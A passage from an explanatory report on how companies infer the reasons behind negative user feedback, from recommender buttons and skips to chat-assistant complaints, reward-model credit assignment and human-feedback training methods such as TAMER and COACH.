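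In a second experiment, the buttons ranked differently. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, used automated accounts that each watched 40 videos on one topic, such as antitheism or right-wing politics, and then tried up to 40 times to remove that topic from their recommendations. "Not interested" removed 88% of the topic's videos from the homepage on average, compared with 49% for "Don't recommend channel". Blocking a channel worked for that channel, but other channels kept supplying videos on the topic. No button significantly changed the recommendations shown beside a playing video.

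The exact percentages are uncertain because each combination of topic and button had only five accounts. But the difference from Mozilla's 11% is so large that the studies' designs probably explain much of it. Mozilla's volunteers rejected all sorts of videos and otherwise used YouTube normally, while the automated accounts repeatedly rejected one topic and watched nothing else in the meantime.

Repeated dislikes help a recommender system infer their cause. Suppose that after one dislike, the topic and the creator are equally likely to be the problem, and the system then shows a video on the same topic by someone else. Suppose also that the user would press dislike 20% of the time if the topic was the problem, and 2% of the time if the creator was. A second dislike would raise the probability that the topic was the problem from 50% to 91%. If the user doesn't press anything, it would fall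 only to 45%, because even annoyed users usually don't press the button.

Liu and colleagues also surveyed American YouTube users and estimated that 44% were unaware of the "Not interested" button. Respondents who had used at least one of the two buttons tended to rate "Don't recommend channel" as more effective, at 4.1 out of 5 compared with 3.4 for "Not interested". It is easier to check whether a channel has gone than to notice that a topic has become rarer.

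### Asking about pairs

ELIXIR shows a user the recommendation beside a film that led to it, and the user says whether they like what the two have in common. For *Fight Club*, Alice would say yes to *Seven Years in Tibet* and *The Prestige* and no to *Pulp Fiction*, without having to name violence as the problem. This is easier than explaining what was wrong with the film on a form, which few people would fill in and which might have no category for surprise endings.

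The method then looks for a vector w to add to every film's vector when making recommendations for Alice. It chooses w to minimise

(1/m) Σ F_ij [cos(v_i, v_j) − cos(v_i + w, v_j + w)] + γ‖w‖².

Here F_ij is positive if she liked the similarity between films i and j and negative if she disliked it, cos is cosine similarity, and m is the number of pairs. The last term keeps w small. Since nobody will rate more than a few pairs, the method first extends each answer to pairs of similar films.

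In the three-number example, w could be (0, 0, −0.9), which subtracts 0.9 from every film's violence score. *Fight Club*'s similarity to *Pulp Fiction* would fall from 0.58 to 0.07, while its similarity to each of the other two films would fall only from 0.58 to 0.48.

Ghazimatin and Saha Roy tested the method on 25 computer science students. The students liked 25% of the top three films the system recommended after learning from 30 ratings of single films, and 51% after it learned from 30 ratings of pairs. The percentages for books were the same.

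This comparison makes pairs look better than they might in other systems, because the study's recommender could respond to a dislike of a single film only by not recommending that film again, whereas Google's model spreads a dislike to similar items. The explanations also made only a small difference. With five pairs per recommendation, students liked 48% of the top three films when the pairs came from explanations and 45% when each recommendation was paired with the least similar films in their history. Each student spent about ten paid hours rating 30 items and 300 pairs, or nearly two minutes per rating.

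### Skips and short views

People skip videos far more often than they give explicit negative feedback. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) examined data from 27,000 users of the Chinese video app Kuaishou, who had watched about 32 million videos in total. Only about 29% of the users had given explicit negative feedback on any video, so companies look for signs of dissatisfaction in viewing behaviour. When Wang and colleagues trained Google's recommender on skips as well, overall enjoyment rose by 0.40% and repeated skips of the same creator fell by 1.44%.

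A skip is even more ambiguous than a dislike. Chang, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Mend the Measurement Gap*, note that a short view can mean that the user didn't like the video, quickly got what they wanted, or was looking for something else. Watch time is also hard to interpret without the video's length, since eight seconds is most of a ten-second clip but a quick exit from a three-minute one. Using the percentage watched instead tends to favour short videos.

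Their model for YouTube Shorts splits the prediction of each reaction into two parts:

prediction = baseline + advantage.

The model adds a baseline and an advantage on a logarithmic scale and converts the sum into a probability. The baseline uses only the video's length, the circumstances of the viewing session and the user's general habits. It is trained separately to predict as much as it can from these inputs, and the advantage accounts for the rest.

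The advantage uses three numbers: how much of the video the user is likely to watch, how likely they are to respond actively, and whether that response will be positive or negative. Together, these distinguish between three users who all watch to the end, then scroll on, press "like" or press "dislike" respectively. The system ignores the second number when ranking videos, because a tendency to press buttons doesn't show what someone enjoys.

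In live tests, the model raised YouTube's main measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67%. The advantage is still not a pure measure of preference, since the baseline can't account for someone who stopped watching because the phone rang.

Surveys show that such inferences can be unreliable. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asked randomly chosen users how well a video matched their interests. Only 48.3% of the videos that Meta's earlier rules had classed as a good match were one. A model trained on the survey answers raised this to 63.2%, and in a test with over 10 million users it cut low survey ratings by 6.84%. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026), which describes a similar project at another short-video platform, also reports fewer dissatisfied answers in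 a seven-day test.

A company that doesn't survey its users can get better at predicting their behaviour without learning what they want. *Multi-Granularity Distribution Modeling for Video Watch Time Prediction via Exponential-Gaussian Mixture Network* (2025) describes a model that predicts viewing time and recognises quick skips on the Chinese app Xiaohongshu. The model increased viewing time by 0.681%, which could reflect more enjoyment or more passive watching.

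TikTok responds to skips, but more strongly to its "Not interested" button. For *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) created automated TikTok accounts with identical viewing histories. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for accounts that skipped everything, and 4.75% for accounts that watched each cooking video and then marked it "Not interested". TikTok therefore gave the button more weight than the viewing time. In 10 of 15 further runs on cooking, fitness and sports betting, the button reduced the topic's share of the feed more than skipping did.

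When accounts that had skipped cooking for 200 videos started watching it again, cooking returned in all five runs. Sports betting returned in two of five. A user who had grown tired of cooking might welcome the topic's return, but someone trying to give up gambling would not, and the viewing record could look the same for both.

### From videos to answers

Some of these methods should work for chat assistants. Developers could copy a conversation, add a downvote to one copy, and measure which features of the later answers change. They could estimate how often users downvote long conversations in general before blaming any particular answer. And they could check their guesses against a random survey, as Meta did.

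Other methods depend on a fixed stock of items. A recommender can show the same video to thousands of people and learn how often they dislike it. An assistant usually writes a new answer each time, so one downvote provides little information until a model generalises from it to similar answers. Similar answers might share the downvoted answer's subject, length, tone or conclusion, and the choice between these features matters as much as it did for Alice.

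Misinterpreting a dislike can also have wider effects in an assistant than in a recommender. If a recommender wrongly infers that someone dislikes cooking, that person misses some good videos. Like an assistant, Google's system trains one model for all its users, but that model can only change which existing videos they see. Training an assistant on downvotes can change how it writes for everyone, including on subjects that nobody complained about.

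A recommender can also drop a subject altogether, because someone who dislikes videos about cancer can do without them. An assistant can't always do this, since someone who asks about their own diagnosis still needs an accurate answer, even if they downvoted the last one.

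## Finding the reason in later messages, or by asking

Unlike video viewers, who usually scroll past what they dislike, people who dislike an assistant's answer often write another message. That message may explain the problem, and even if it doesn't, it can change which cause seems most likely, as the request for three sentences did in the café example. A company can also ask the user directly, but this interrupts them.

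### What users write after a bad answer

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sorted the feedback users give while chatting into five types. One of the three researchers read 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats with 25 language models, and kept 223 after removing those that were offensive or not in English. Feedback appeared in 77 of these, with 101 cases in all.

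| Type of feedback | Example | Cases | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 | The cause, if the new wording adds something |
| Asking for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 | What was missing or doubtful |
| Pointing out an error, with a correction | "No, I wanted you to..." | 18 | What the user thinks should change |
| Pointing out an error, without a correction | "That's incorrect" | 13 | Little more than a downvote |
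| Praise | "Thank you!" | 9 | That the answer was good |

Users told the assistant how to fix the answer in only 18 of the 92 negative cases (20%). Most often they rephrased the request, which reveals the cause only when the new wording is compared with the old. If a user asks for a summary of an article and then for one that a ten-year-old could follow, the first summary was probably too difficult. If the user repeats the request almost word for word, the company learns little about what was wrong.

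The researchers left out another type from earlier work, in which the user ignores an error and carries on, because nothing in the text shows it. Ignoring errors may be common. In a sample of 100 conversations with a chatbot from 2019, annotators marked 48 errors, but users gave feedback only 11 times.

These types describe how users complain. The labels in *WildFeedback* are closer to causes: the user felt ignored, wanted more detail, preferred another style, had got better service elsewhere, or expected something the assistant couldn't do. A message may need both kinds of label. For example, "No, I wanted bullet points" is a correction, and the user made it because they preferred another style.

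A clear complaint can still be mistaken. Students in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* sent ChatGPT messages such as "thats wrong its A", and one argued that ChatGPT must be wrong because of the mark a friend had received. A company has to find out who was right before it can learn from such messages.

### How Alexa learned from rephrasing

*Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Roshan Ghias and colleagues, 2019) describes how Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, used customers' follow-up requests to correct its mistakes. The system found requests that usually failed and replaced them with wording that had worked for other customers. One such request was "play maj and dragons", in which Alexa's speech recognition had misheard the name of the band Imagine Dragons. When Alexa couldn't find the artist, some customers gave up, some asked for pop music instead,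 and some repeated the name more clearly.

The system used three months of anonymised logs from millions of customers. It grouped requests into sessions, with at most 45 seconds between consecutive requests. A session counted as a failure if the customer cut Alexa off, for example by saying "stop", or gave up after Alexa failed to carry out a request. Every other session counted as a success.

For a failing request s, the system scored each possible replacement t as

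P(success | t) × [P₁(s→t) + P₂(s→t) + P₃(s→t) + …],

where P(success | t) is the chance that a session ends successfully right after t, and Pₙ(s→t) is the chance that someone who says s will say t exactly n requests later. The system replaced s if the best score was higher than the original request's own chance of success.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that after "play maj and dragons" 60% of customers give up, 30% say "play imagine dragons" and 10% say "play pop music", and that sessions end successfully after 95% of requests for the band and 98% of requests for pop. The band scores 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.285 and pop music scores 0.10 × 0.98 = 0.098. The band has the higher score and the original request never succeeds, so Alexa would play Imagine Dragons. It would not ask first, because the researchers considered asking for confirmation annoying in itself.

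The method was 93.4% accurate on a sample of 5,679 replacements that annotators checked. In an A/B test lasting more than two weeks, replacing requests cut the rate of failed interactions by more than 30%.

Some of the system's mistakes are relevant to chat assistants. It changed "play carter five by lil wayne" to a request for *Carter Four*, an earlier album. The researchers suggest that in such cases the original request had often failed for a time, so customers asked for something similar. The system also changed a request for a particular playlist to "shuffle my songs", probably because customers had tried several things before settling for that. In both cases the later request showed what customers would accept rather than what they had wanted.

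Alexa also had an easier task than a chat assistant. Thousands of people ask for the same song, and it is usually obvious whether the right song is playing. Requests to a chat assistant vary much more, and a user who stops writing may be satisfied or fed up. Alexa's rule would count most conversations that end this way as successes.

### How Microsoft turned votes into a rubric

Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models*, started from conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Their method, called SPUR, has three steps:

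1. GPT-4 reads each conversation along with the user's vote, and lists up to three ways in which the user showed satisfaction or dissatisfaction.
2. GPT-4 condenses these lists into a short rubric of common signs. It works in batches, revising the rubric each time, because the full set is too long to read at once.
3. GPT-4 uses the rubric to score conversations that have no votes.

The researchers report that SPUR predicted satisfaction more accurately than existing methods when few labelled conversations were available. SPUR also lets a developer see which signs produced a score, while a reward model gives only the score.

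But many of the signs in the rubric are symptoms of dissatisfaction, not causes. A user who keeps rephrasing a question is probably dissatisfied, and the rubric will pick that up without showing whether the answers were false, vague or too long. A rubric can also predict votes well without explaining each one correctly. If GPT-4 attributed every downvote on a long, inaccurate answer to its length, the resulting rubric might still predict votes on other long answers.

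SPUR also assumes that every conversation is either satisfying or dissatisfying. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) tested it on conversations that could also be neutral and had to treat scores close to zero as a third category. Others have used SPUR mainly for its total score. *Speaking the Right Language* (2025) subtracted the dissatisfaction score from the satisfaction score to get one number between −100 and 100, which makes conversations easy to compare but again leaves out the reasons for the score.

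### How well models recognise complaints

Even explicit complaints can be hard for a model to pick out. In the 2024 study, Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave Mixtral, an open language model, their five types of feedback and asked it to find feedback in the conversations they had labelled by hand. It marked 134 passages. Of these, 58 matched one of the 101 real cases, and it chose the right type for 38.

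Many of the other passages were debatable. In one conversation, a user asked how the assistant worked, got a general description, and then asked whether they could make one on their own computer. Mixtral labelled this a request for clarification, while the researchers considered it a new question. Mixtral did much worse when asked to find and rate signs of satisfaction without the list of types. It marked 693 passages, none of which matched. Its confidence ratings didn't help either, because it gave the top rating to more than 96% of the cases it found.

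In a 2025 study of logged chats, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a better prompt with worked examples. They tested it on 108 conversations in which they had labelled every user message after the first. Of the messages the model flagged, 61% contained feedback, but it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback. GPT-4o-mini is old, and current models would presumably do better. Some of the difficulty would remain, though, because people also disagree about how to label feedback. When two of the researchers labelled the same conversations, their agreement on the exact type was 0.60, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

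### Guessing what users don't say

Dissatisfaction that users never express is harder still to detect. For *ThoughtTrace*, published in May 2026, Jin and colleagues recruited 1,058 people to chat with one of 20 language models about tasks of their own choosing. While chatting, participants wrote down why they sent each message and how they felt about each answer, in notes hidden from the models. The study collected 2,155 conversations with 10,174 recorded thoughts.

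The researchers then asked GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to infer the users' thoughts. For reactions to an answer, the models could read the conversation so far and the user's next message, if there was one. An LLM judge scored how well each guess matched what the user had written, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average score for reactions was 2.54, which is between "minimal" and "partial" overlap. The average for the reasons behind messages was 2.93. Gemini scored highest on reactions, at 2.87.

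More capable models may improve on this, but only up to a point, because the same conversation often fits several different reactions. The user's next message wouldn't always show which one they had. When the judge rated how well users' next messages covered their private reactions, the average was only 2.00.

Private thoughts revealed 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction in these conversations, compared with 450 in the messages. Even a system that recognised every complaint in the text would therefore have missed more than half the cases.

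The private complaints also differ from those in chat logs. Of the reactions, 72.2% were positive and 3.4% expressed partial satisfaction. The rest were about relevance (11.9%), presentation (6.4%) and whether the answer covered too much or too little (6.1%). There was no separate category for factual errors, which were prominent among the complaints annotators found for *WildFeedback*. Some errors may be in the relevance category, and users can't object to errors they don't notice. But the difference suggests that people are more likely to speak up about a wrong answer than about a merely generic one.

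Much of this hidden dissatisfaction looks like ordinary conversation. *BoRP* (2026) uses a rubric that scores users' acceptance of an answer from 1, for insults or total rejection, to 5, for strong praise. A user who asks a related follow-up question gets a 4, which is reasonable on average. In *ThoughtTrace*, however, 57% of user messages built on the previous task, and users mostly did this regardless of what they privately thought of the answer. Only 2.9% of messages tried to get a better answer to the same request. The traveller who found a checklist too generic and asked for a more structured one would probably have scored a 4 on *BoRP*'s rubric.

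In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of detecting dissatisfaction from text. They used 107 English conversations from the study by Kim and colleagues, in which ChatGPT users had marked the answers that disappointed them. Each method ranked 824 user messages by how likely they were to follow a disappointing answer. A random ranking would score 17.8%, the share of messages that followed such an answer, and a perfect ranking would score 100%.

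| What the method could read | Small trained model | GPT-5.1, prompted | Anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's answer | 32.0% | 20.3% | 26.2% |
| The user's next message | 33.1% | 25.9% | 20.0% |
| Both | 33.0% | 19.9% | 27.5% |
| The user's messages before and after the answer | 33.2% | 23.7% | 32.8% |

The small model had trained on other messages from the same dataset. It did almost as well with the answer alone as with the user's reaction, so it may mostly have learned which kinds of answers disappoint people. GPT-5.1 did better with the reaction than with the answer, but worse when it had both. In one case it seems to have mistaken a change of subject for dissatisfaction.

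The anomaly detector, which looks for unusual inputs, did best when it could compare a message with the user's previous one. This helped most with short, abrupt messages, such as "SHORTER" from a user who had just asked for an Instagram profile text. The detector missed users who repeated a request in the same style, such as one who wrote "10 more" and then "5 more".

The dataset is small, and messages from one conversation could appear in both the training and test data, so the small differences in the table mean little. The cues may also vary between languages. In a small set of Japanese conversations, one user told ChatGPT that it had the wrong programme and corrected it, but didn't mark the answer as dissatisfying. That message is a clear complaint under the usual taxonomy.

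Knowing the user helps somewhat in detecting dissatisfaction. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses ratings from 1 to 5 that 90 Chinese users gave to 6,474 answers about recipes, gifts, travel and learning new skills. It counts ratings of 3 or below as dissatisfied and measures detection with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if a method finds most of the dissatisfied cases and raises few false alarms. LLM judges that were not given the user's past ratings scored from 0.17 to 0.30, and the best of them was modelled on SPUR.

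The researchers then gave a judge a summary of what the same user had liked and disliked in other kinds of task. A model wrote the summary by comparing answers the user had rated 3 with those rated 4, looking for what made an answer just good enough. Adding the summary raised F1 to 0.37. In the café calculation, this corresponds to improving the prior. But the method requires many past ratings, which most users never provide.

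*From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) reports similar limits for AI-written summaries in search results. Automatic measures of summary quality correlated only weakly with the satisfaction users reported, and fixed rules for interpreting users' behaviour in other settings worked poorly for these summaries.

### Does knowing the reason improve the model?

If a user says what was wrong with an answer, the company could have a model rewrite the answer to address the complaint and then train on the new version. Researchers disagree about how much this helps.

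Early evidence was positive but modest. In 2024, Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on answers that users had praised. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's 78% of the time. But training on the same number of randomly chosen chats achieved 75%, so most of the gain came from training on any chats, whether or not users had praised the answers. Further training that included answers users had called wrong raised the rate from 78% to 79%.

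Liu and colleagues tested more directly what complaints add. For each of 20,000 conversations in which a user had complained, they had GPT-4o-mini write two new answers, one from the original request alone and one from the request, the first answer and the complaint. They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on each set of answers and tested them on MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short questions, and WildBench, whose questions are longer and more complex.

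| Source of chats and model trained | MT-Bench, request only | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, request only | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.65 | 24.47 |
| LMSYS, Mistral | 5.87 | 5.86 | 48.97 | 41.47 |
| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 | 27.97 | 23.38 |
| WildChat, Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.66 | 31.80 |

Using the complaint helped in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench and hurt in all four on WildBench. The researchers suggest that using it taught the models to guess what users wanted but hadn't asked for. For example, if a user asks for a chart and then asks for a label on one axis, the new training answer includes the label from the start. That may be useful when a request is vague, but WildBench requests tend to spell out what the user wants, so additions can make an answer worse.

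In 2026, Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied that complaints are useful and that automatic evaluation hides their usefulness. Their evidence includes the experiment with planted errors, in which a larger and a smaller model both repaired more answers the more they were told about the error. The errors were small but serious. One removed the condition from a database command for deleting inactive users, so the command would delete every user.

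The researchers then selected cases where the repair made with feedback had fixed the problem and the one made without it had not. They gave both repairs, but not the feedback, to Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge. They also did this with complaints from real chats.

| Source of the fault | Model making the repairs | Pairs | Judge preferred the repair that fixed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | Larger | 205 | 54.6% |
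| Planted | Smaller | 574 | 80.9% |
| Real chats | Larger | 215 | 34% |
| Real chats | Smaller | 274 | 54% |

The judge could also declare a tie, which counted as a failure, so these figures are not directly comparable with a coin toss, but they are still low. The judge chose the correct answer at least 96% of the time when the planted error was the only difference between the two answers, but did much worse when they also differed in wording and layout. Repairs made without feedback changed the style of an answer more often, and the judge seems to have favored these changes.

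The researchers argue that judges tend to miss the errors that models can't repair by themselves. When the larger model judged the smaller one's repairs, it was right 87.7% of the time on questions where it had fixed the error without help, and 72.2% of the time on those where it had needed feedback.

The figures for planted errors are more convincing than those for real chats. With planted errors, the researchers knew the solution, and agreement between the model that checked the repairs and a human annotator was high (0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement). In real chats, agreement was only 0.24, and a repair counted as successful if it did what the user had asked for, even if the user was mistaken. Some of the judge's apparent failures may therefore have been reasonable decisions to reject a change that made the answer worse.

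This explains part of what Liu and colleagues found. Before they trained anything, a reward model preferred the new answer written without the complaint 81% of the time when the complaint was left out of its input, but only 52% when it was included. The training results are harder to explain this way. The 2026 experiments didn't train any models, and GPT-4 scored both of Liu and colleagues' benchmarks, so a blind spot in GPT-4 could explain the results only if it were much worse on WildBench than on MT-Bench. That is possible, because faults in long answers are harder to see, but nobody has shown it.

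The blind spot also affects attempts to explain bare downvotes. If a user downvotes an answer because of an error that the company's LLM judge can't detect, the judge may attribute the downvote to the answer's length or to an unreasonable user. This could have happened on the paper-review website, where a judge classed some downvoted comments as correct but dismissed by the author. Some of those authors may have known something about their work that wasn't available to the judge.

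### What a company can ask

The easiest way to ask is to show a menu of reasons after a downvote. Users can answer with one tap, and the answers are easy to count. But the list limits what the company can learn. All three kinds of private complaint in *ThoughtTrace* (relevance, presentation and scope) would probably have ended up under "not helpful" in the "helpful, honest, and harmless" checkboxes that ChatGPT had in 2023. A company that read only the totals would know that many answers were unhelpful, but not whether to make them shorter or more specific.

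More options would help with that, but not with every cause. The café owner who doesn't want to hear that the business will lose money would probably tick "inaccurate", and so would someone who had found a real mistake. If both sincerely choose the same option, no list can separate them. A company could instead ask which statement was wrong and then check it.

Users can give any reason in a text box, but writing one takes more effort and they may not be able to explain what bothered them. Their explanations are valuable when they do give them. Jin and colleagues trained one small model on answers rewritten to address users' private complaints, and another on answers rewritten using only the users' next messages. The first model won 47.9% of comparisons on a standard benchmark and the second won 44.0%, up from 24.6% before training. The researchers also found more than twice as many bad answers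 from the private notes as from the next messages, so the first model's advantage may come from the number of complaints as well as their content. These users were paid to explain themselves, and the researchers warn that asking people to record their thoughts may change how they think and what they write.

An assistant can also ask before it answers. Asking "Do you have any dietary requirements?" would have prevented the complaint about the pasta recipe that wasn't vegan. But then everyone who asks for a pasta recipe has to answer the question, including the majority who would have been happy with the original recipe.

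Finally, a company can show a user two answers to the same request and ask which is better. The website behind the LMSYS conversations does this with answers from two anonymous models. Because the same person judges both answers, the comparison removes differences in mood, subject and willingness to vote, which distort single votes. But if the answers differ in many ways, the company can't tell from the choice why the user made it.

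That would change if the assistant varied one thing at a time. After a downvote on the café answer, it could offer a version with the same verdict at a third of the length. If the user prefers it, length was probably at least part of the problem. The method works less well for accuracy, because users may not spot the difference. Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked annotators to compare the repaired answers in their experiment, but the annotators struggled because the answers were long and often required specialist knowledge. If one version of the café answer were gloomy and the other encouraging, the user's choice would show which they preferred to hear, but it would not be evidence about the café's finances.

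### When a question is worth the interruption

Liu and colleagues study implicit feedback partly because asking for feedback can be disruptive. Whether the disruption is worthwhile depends on how uncertain the company is and how many people reply. Let m be the probability of the most likely cause and r the share of users who answer the question. If everyone who answers names the true cause, each question adds on average

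r × (1 − m)

correct guesses. The table applies this to the café example, assuming that 20% of users reply.

| What the company has seen | Most likely cause | Right without asking | Right after asking | Questions per extra correct guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A downvote | Unwelcome truth | 45% | 56% | 9 |
| A downvote and "Give me that in three sentences" | Excess length | 79% | 83% | 24 |
| A downvote and "That's wrong" | Error or unwelcome truth | 49% | 59% | 10 |

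Asking is least useful after the request for three sentences, because the user has already given the reason. After "That's wrong", the cause is still unclear, but asking may not reveal it, because users who dislike a correct answer may not realise it is correct. Checking the figures would be more reliable and wouldn't interrupt the user.

Whether to ask also depends on the stakes. Nine interruptions are hard to justify if they only reveal that one user dislikes bullet points, but they are well worth it if they reveal that an assistant has given a wrong dose of a medicine.

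Some systems try to ask only unhappy users. Don-Yehiya and colleagues cite a 2019 proposal by Hancock and colleagues for a chatbot that estimates the user's satisfaction and asks for feedback only when the estimate is low. This spares most people the question, but it depends on detecting dissatisfaction, which current methods do poorly. It would miss many unhappy users who don't show it, and the company knows least about those users. Asking after a downvote relies on a much clearer signal, but it reaches only people who vote.

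A company that wants to train a model, rather than fix one conversation, can question a sample of dissatisfied users instead of all of them. If it asked 2,000 randomly chosen downvoters and 20% replied, it could use the 400 answers to estimate the share of downvotes due to each common cause to within about five percentage points, assuming that those who replied resembled those who didn't. It could then use those shares to check the causes that its models infer for everyone else.

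## Locating the fault within an answer or a conversation

Even if a company knows that a user downvoted an answer because of a factual error, it has to find the error. A language model writes by giving each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability and picking one. Training adjusts these probabilities token by token, so the company needs a way to decide which tokens to make less likely.

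### One score for every token

The simplest method gives every token the score of the whole answer. If a user downvotes a 200-token answer in which three tokens are wrong, training makes all 200 less likely, including the 197 that were not wrong. Li, Nijkamp and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* that this kind of scoring treats a small arithmetic slip in a long derivation the same as complete nonsense.

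Averaging over many votes can remove the penalty from some of the tokens that weren't at fault, because they also appear in good answers. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers contain a wrong dose of a medicine, users downvote exactly those 100, and training scores each answer relative to the average. The table gives invented numbers for two harmless features of these answers.

| Feature | Faulty answers that have it | Good answers that have it | Downvote rate when present |
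|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the question | 50 of 100 | 450 of 900 | 10% |
| Names a medicine | 100 of 100 | 200 of 900 | 33% |

Answers that restate the question get downvotes at the average rate, so the penalties and rewards for restating it cancel out. Answers that name a medicine get them more than three times as often, so training discourages naming medicines. Wrong doses are penalized even more because they appear only in downvoted answers. Collecting more votes would not remove the penalty on medicine names, because averaging works only for tokens that occur independently of the fault.

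### Reaction times, expectations and silence

Researchers who trained robots and simulated characters with human feedback faced this problem before chat assistants existed. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, a system in which a person rates a machine's behaviour as it acts. The system learns to predict the ratings and chooses the action with the highest predicted rating.

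When the machine acts quickly, TAMER divides each rating among several recent actions. People take about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react, so the actions taken that long before the rating share it. A robot that chooses an action every 33 milliseconds makes about 18 choices in that 0.6-second window, and if they share the rating equally, each gets about 5.5% of it.

Reaction time is much less informative in a chat. A user might read the whole answer, look something up, and press thumbs-down a minute later, so the delay wouldn't show which sentence was at fault.

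TAMER also assumes that people rate an action the same way regardless of how the machine usually behaves. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this by asking people to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without walking on certain squares. Participants learned that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and watched it behave that way twice. On the third attempt, every dog took the "alright" route, which avoided the forbidden squares but wasn't the shortest. The table shows how participants rated the first step of that attempt, on a scale from −50 to 50.

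| Dog's earlier behaviour | Average rating of the same step |
|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

People praised the step if it was an improvement and criticised it if it wasn't. The researchers therefore built a system, COACH, that treats a rating as an estimate of the action's advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Here Q(s, a) is how well we expect things to go if the machine takes action a in situation s, and V(s) is how well we expect them to go if it behaves as usual. As the machine improves, V rises, so the same action's advantage can change from positive to negative.

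If chat users behave like the dog trainers, a downvote shows an answer was worse than the user had come to expect. A mediocre answer that pleased users of a weak model might annoy users of a better one, so old votes could mislead a company training a new model.

COACH also let the trainer choose how far back a rating reached. On a small wheeled robot, an ordinary rating of +1 or −1 mostly affected actions from the last second or so, and its effect halved with every 0.45 seconds further back. The effect of a special +4 rating halved only about every four minutes, so the trainer could use it to reward a long sequence of actions. One of the researchers taught the robot five behaviours this way, each in under two minutes. With TAMER, the robot learned only the three simpler ones. A thumbs-down button has no equivalent setting, so a user presses the same button to object to a phrase, an answer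 or the last half hour of conversation.

Silence can also help locate a fault, but its meaning depends on the person. Loftin et al. (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, found that some trainers say nothing when an action is right and others say nothing when it is wrong. Suppose right and wrong actions are equally common, and a trainer praises 80% of right actions but criticises only 20% of wrong ones. An action that gets no response is then 80% likely to be wrong. If the trainer had the opposite habits, the action would be 80% likely to be right. Algorithms that took these habits into account learned a simple task faster than those that treated feedback as a number.

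Most chat users vote too rarely for their silence to mean much. In the earlier example of 1,000 conversations, 10% of users were dissatisfied, and a user who didn't vote still had a 9.2% chance of being dissatisfied. Silence is more informative from someone who votes often. If such a user doesn't vote on four answers and then downvotes the fifth, the fault is probably in the fifth.

### Dividing up a reward model's score

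A reward model scores an answer as a whole, but some tokens affect the score more than others. In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) estimated each token's influence from the model's attention weights, which control how much the model draws on each token in its computation. They rescaled the weights to add up to one, then multiplied each weight by the score to get that token's share.

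Another method, *RED* (2024), uses the reward model to score the partial answer after each token, and credits that token with the change in score. The table applies both methods to an invented four-sentence answer about the café, with whole sentences in place of tokens. The reward model's score starts at zero and ends at −0.4, and the attention weights are 20%, 10%, 60% and 10%.

| Sentence | Score so far | Equal shares | Shares by attention | Change in score |
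|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describes the location | 0.2 | −0.10 | −0.08 | +0.2 |
| Lists the competitors | 0.3 | −0.10 | −0.04 | +0.1 |
| Gets the rent wrong | −0.5 | −0.10 | −0.24 | −0.8 |
| Suggests next steps | −0.4 | −0.10 | −0.04 | +0.1 |

Both methods assign most of the penalty to the third sentence, but only *RED* gives the others any credit. Attention weights are never negative, so when the total is negative, every sentence gets a penalty. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

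They compared their method with giving the whole score at the end of the answer, as ordinary RLHF does, and with dividing it equally. The table shows the average score from the reward model during training.

| Task | Whole score at the end | Equal shares | Shares by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Answers to users' requests | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

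Attention helped most with film reviews, where a few words such as "wonderful" can decide the score. With answers to users' requests, the task closest to a chat assistant's, giving every token an equal share of the reward produced 0.66 points of the 0.77-point improvement, so most of the benefit came from giving the model feedback throughout the answer rather than from finding the right tokens.

These methods also cannot correct the reward model. The shares add up to a fixed multiple of the original score, so the same answer still scores highest. If a reward model has learned from downvotes to give bad news lower scores, dividing up its score will put the blame on the sentence with the bad news, even if that sentence is true.

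### Rescoring an answer after the user replies

If the user writes again, the new message can help locate the fault. Earlier methods sorted such messages into types or used them to rewrite the answer. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) used these messages to score the original answer token by token.

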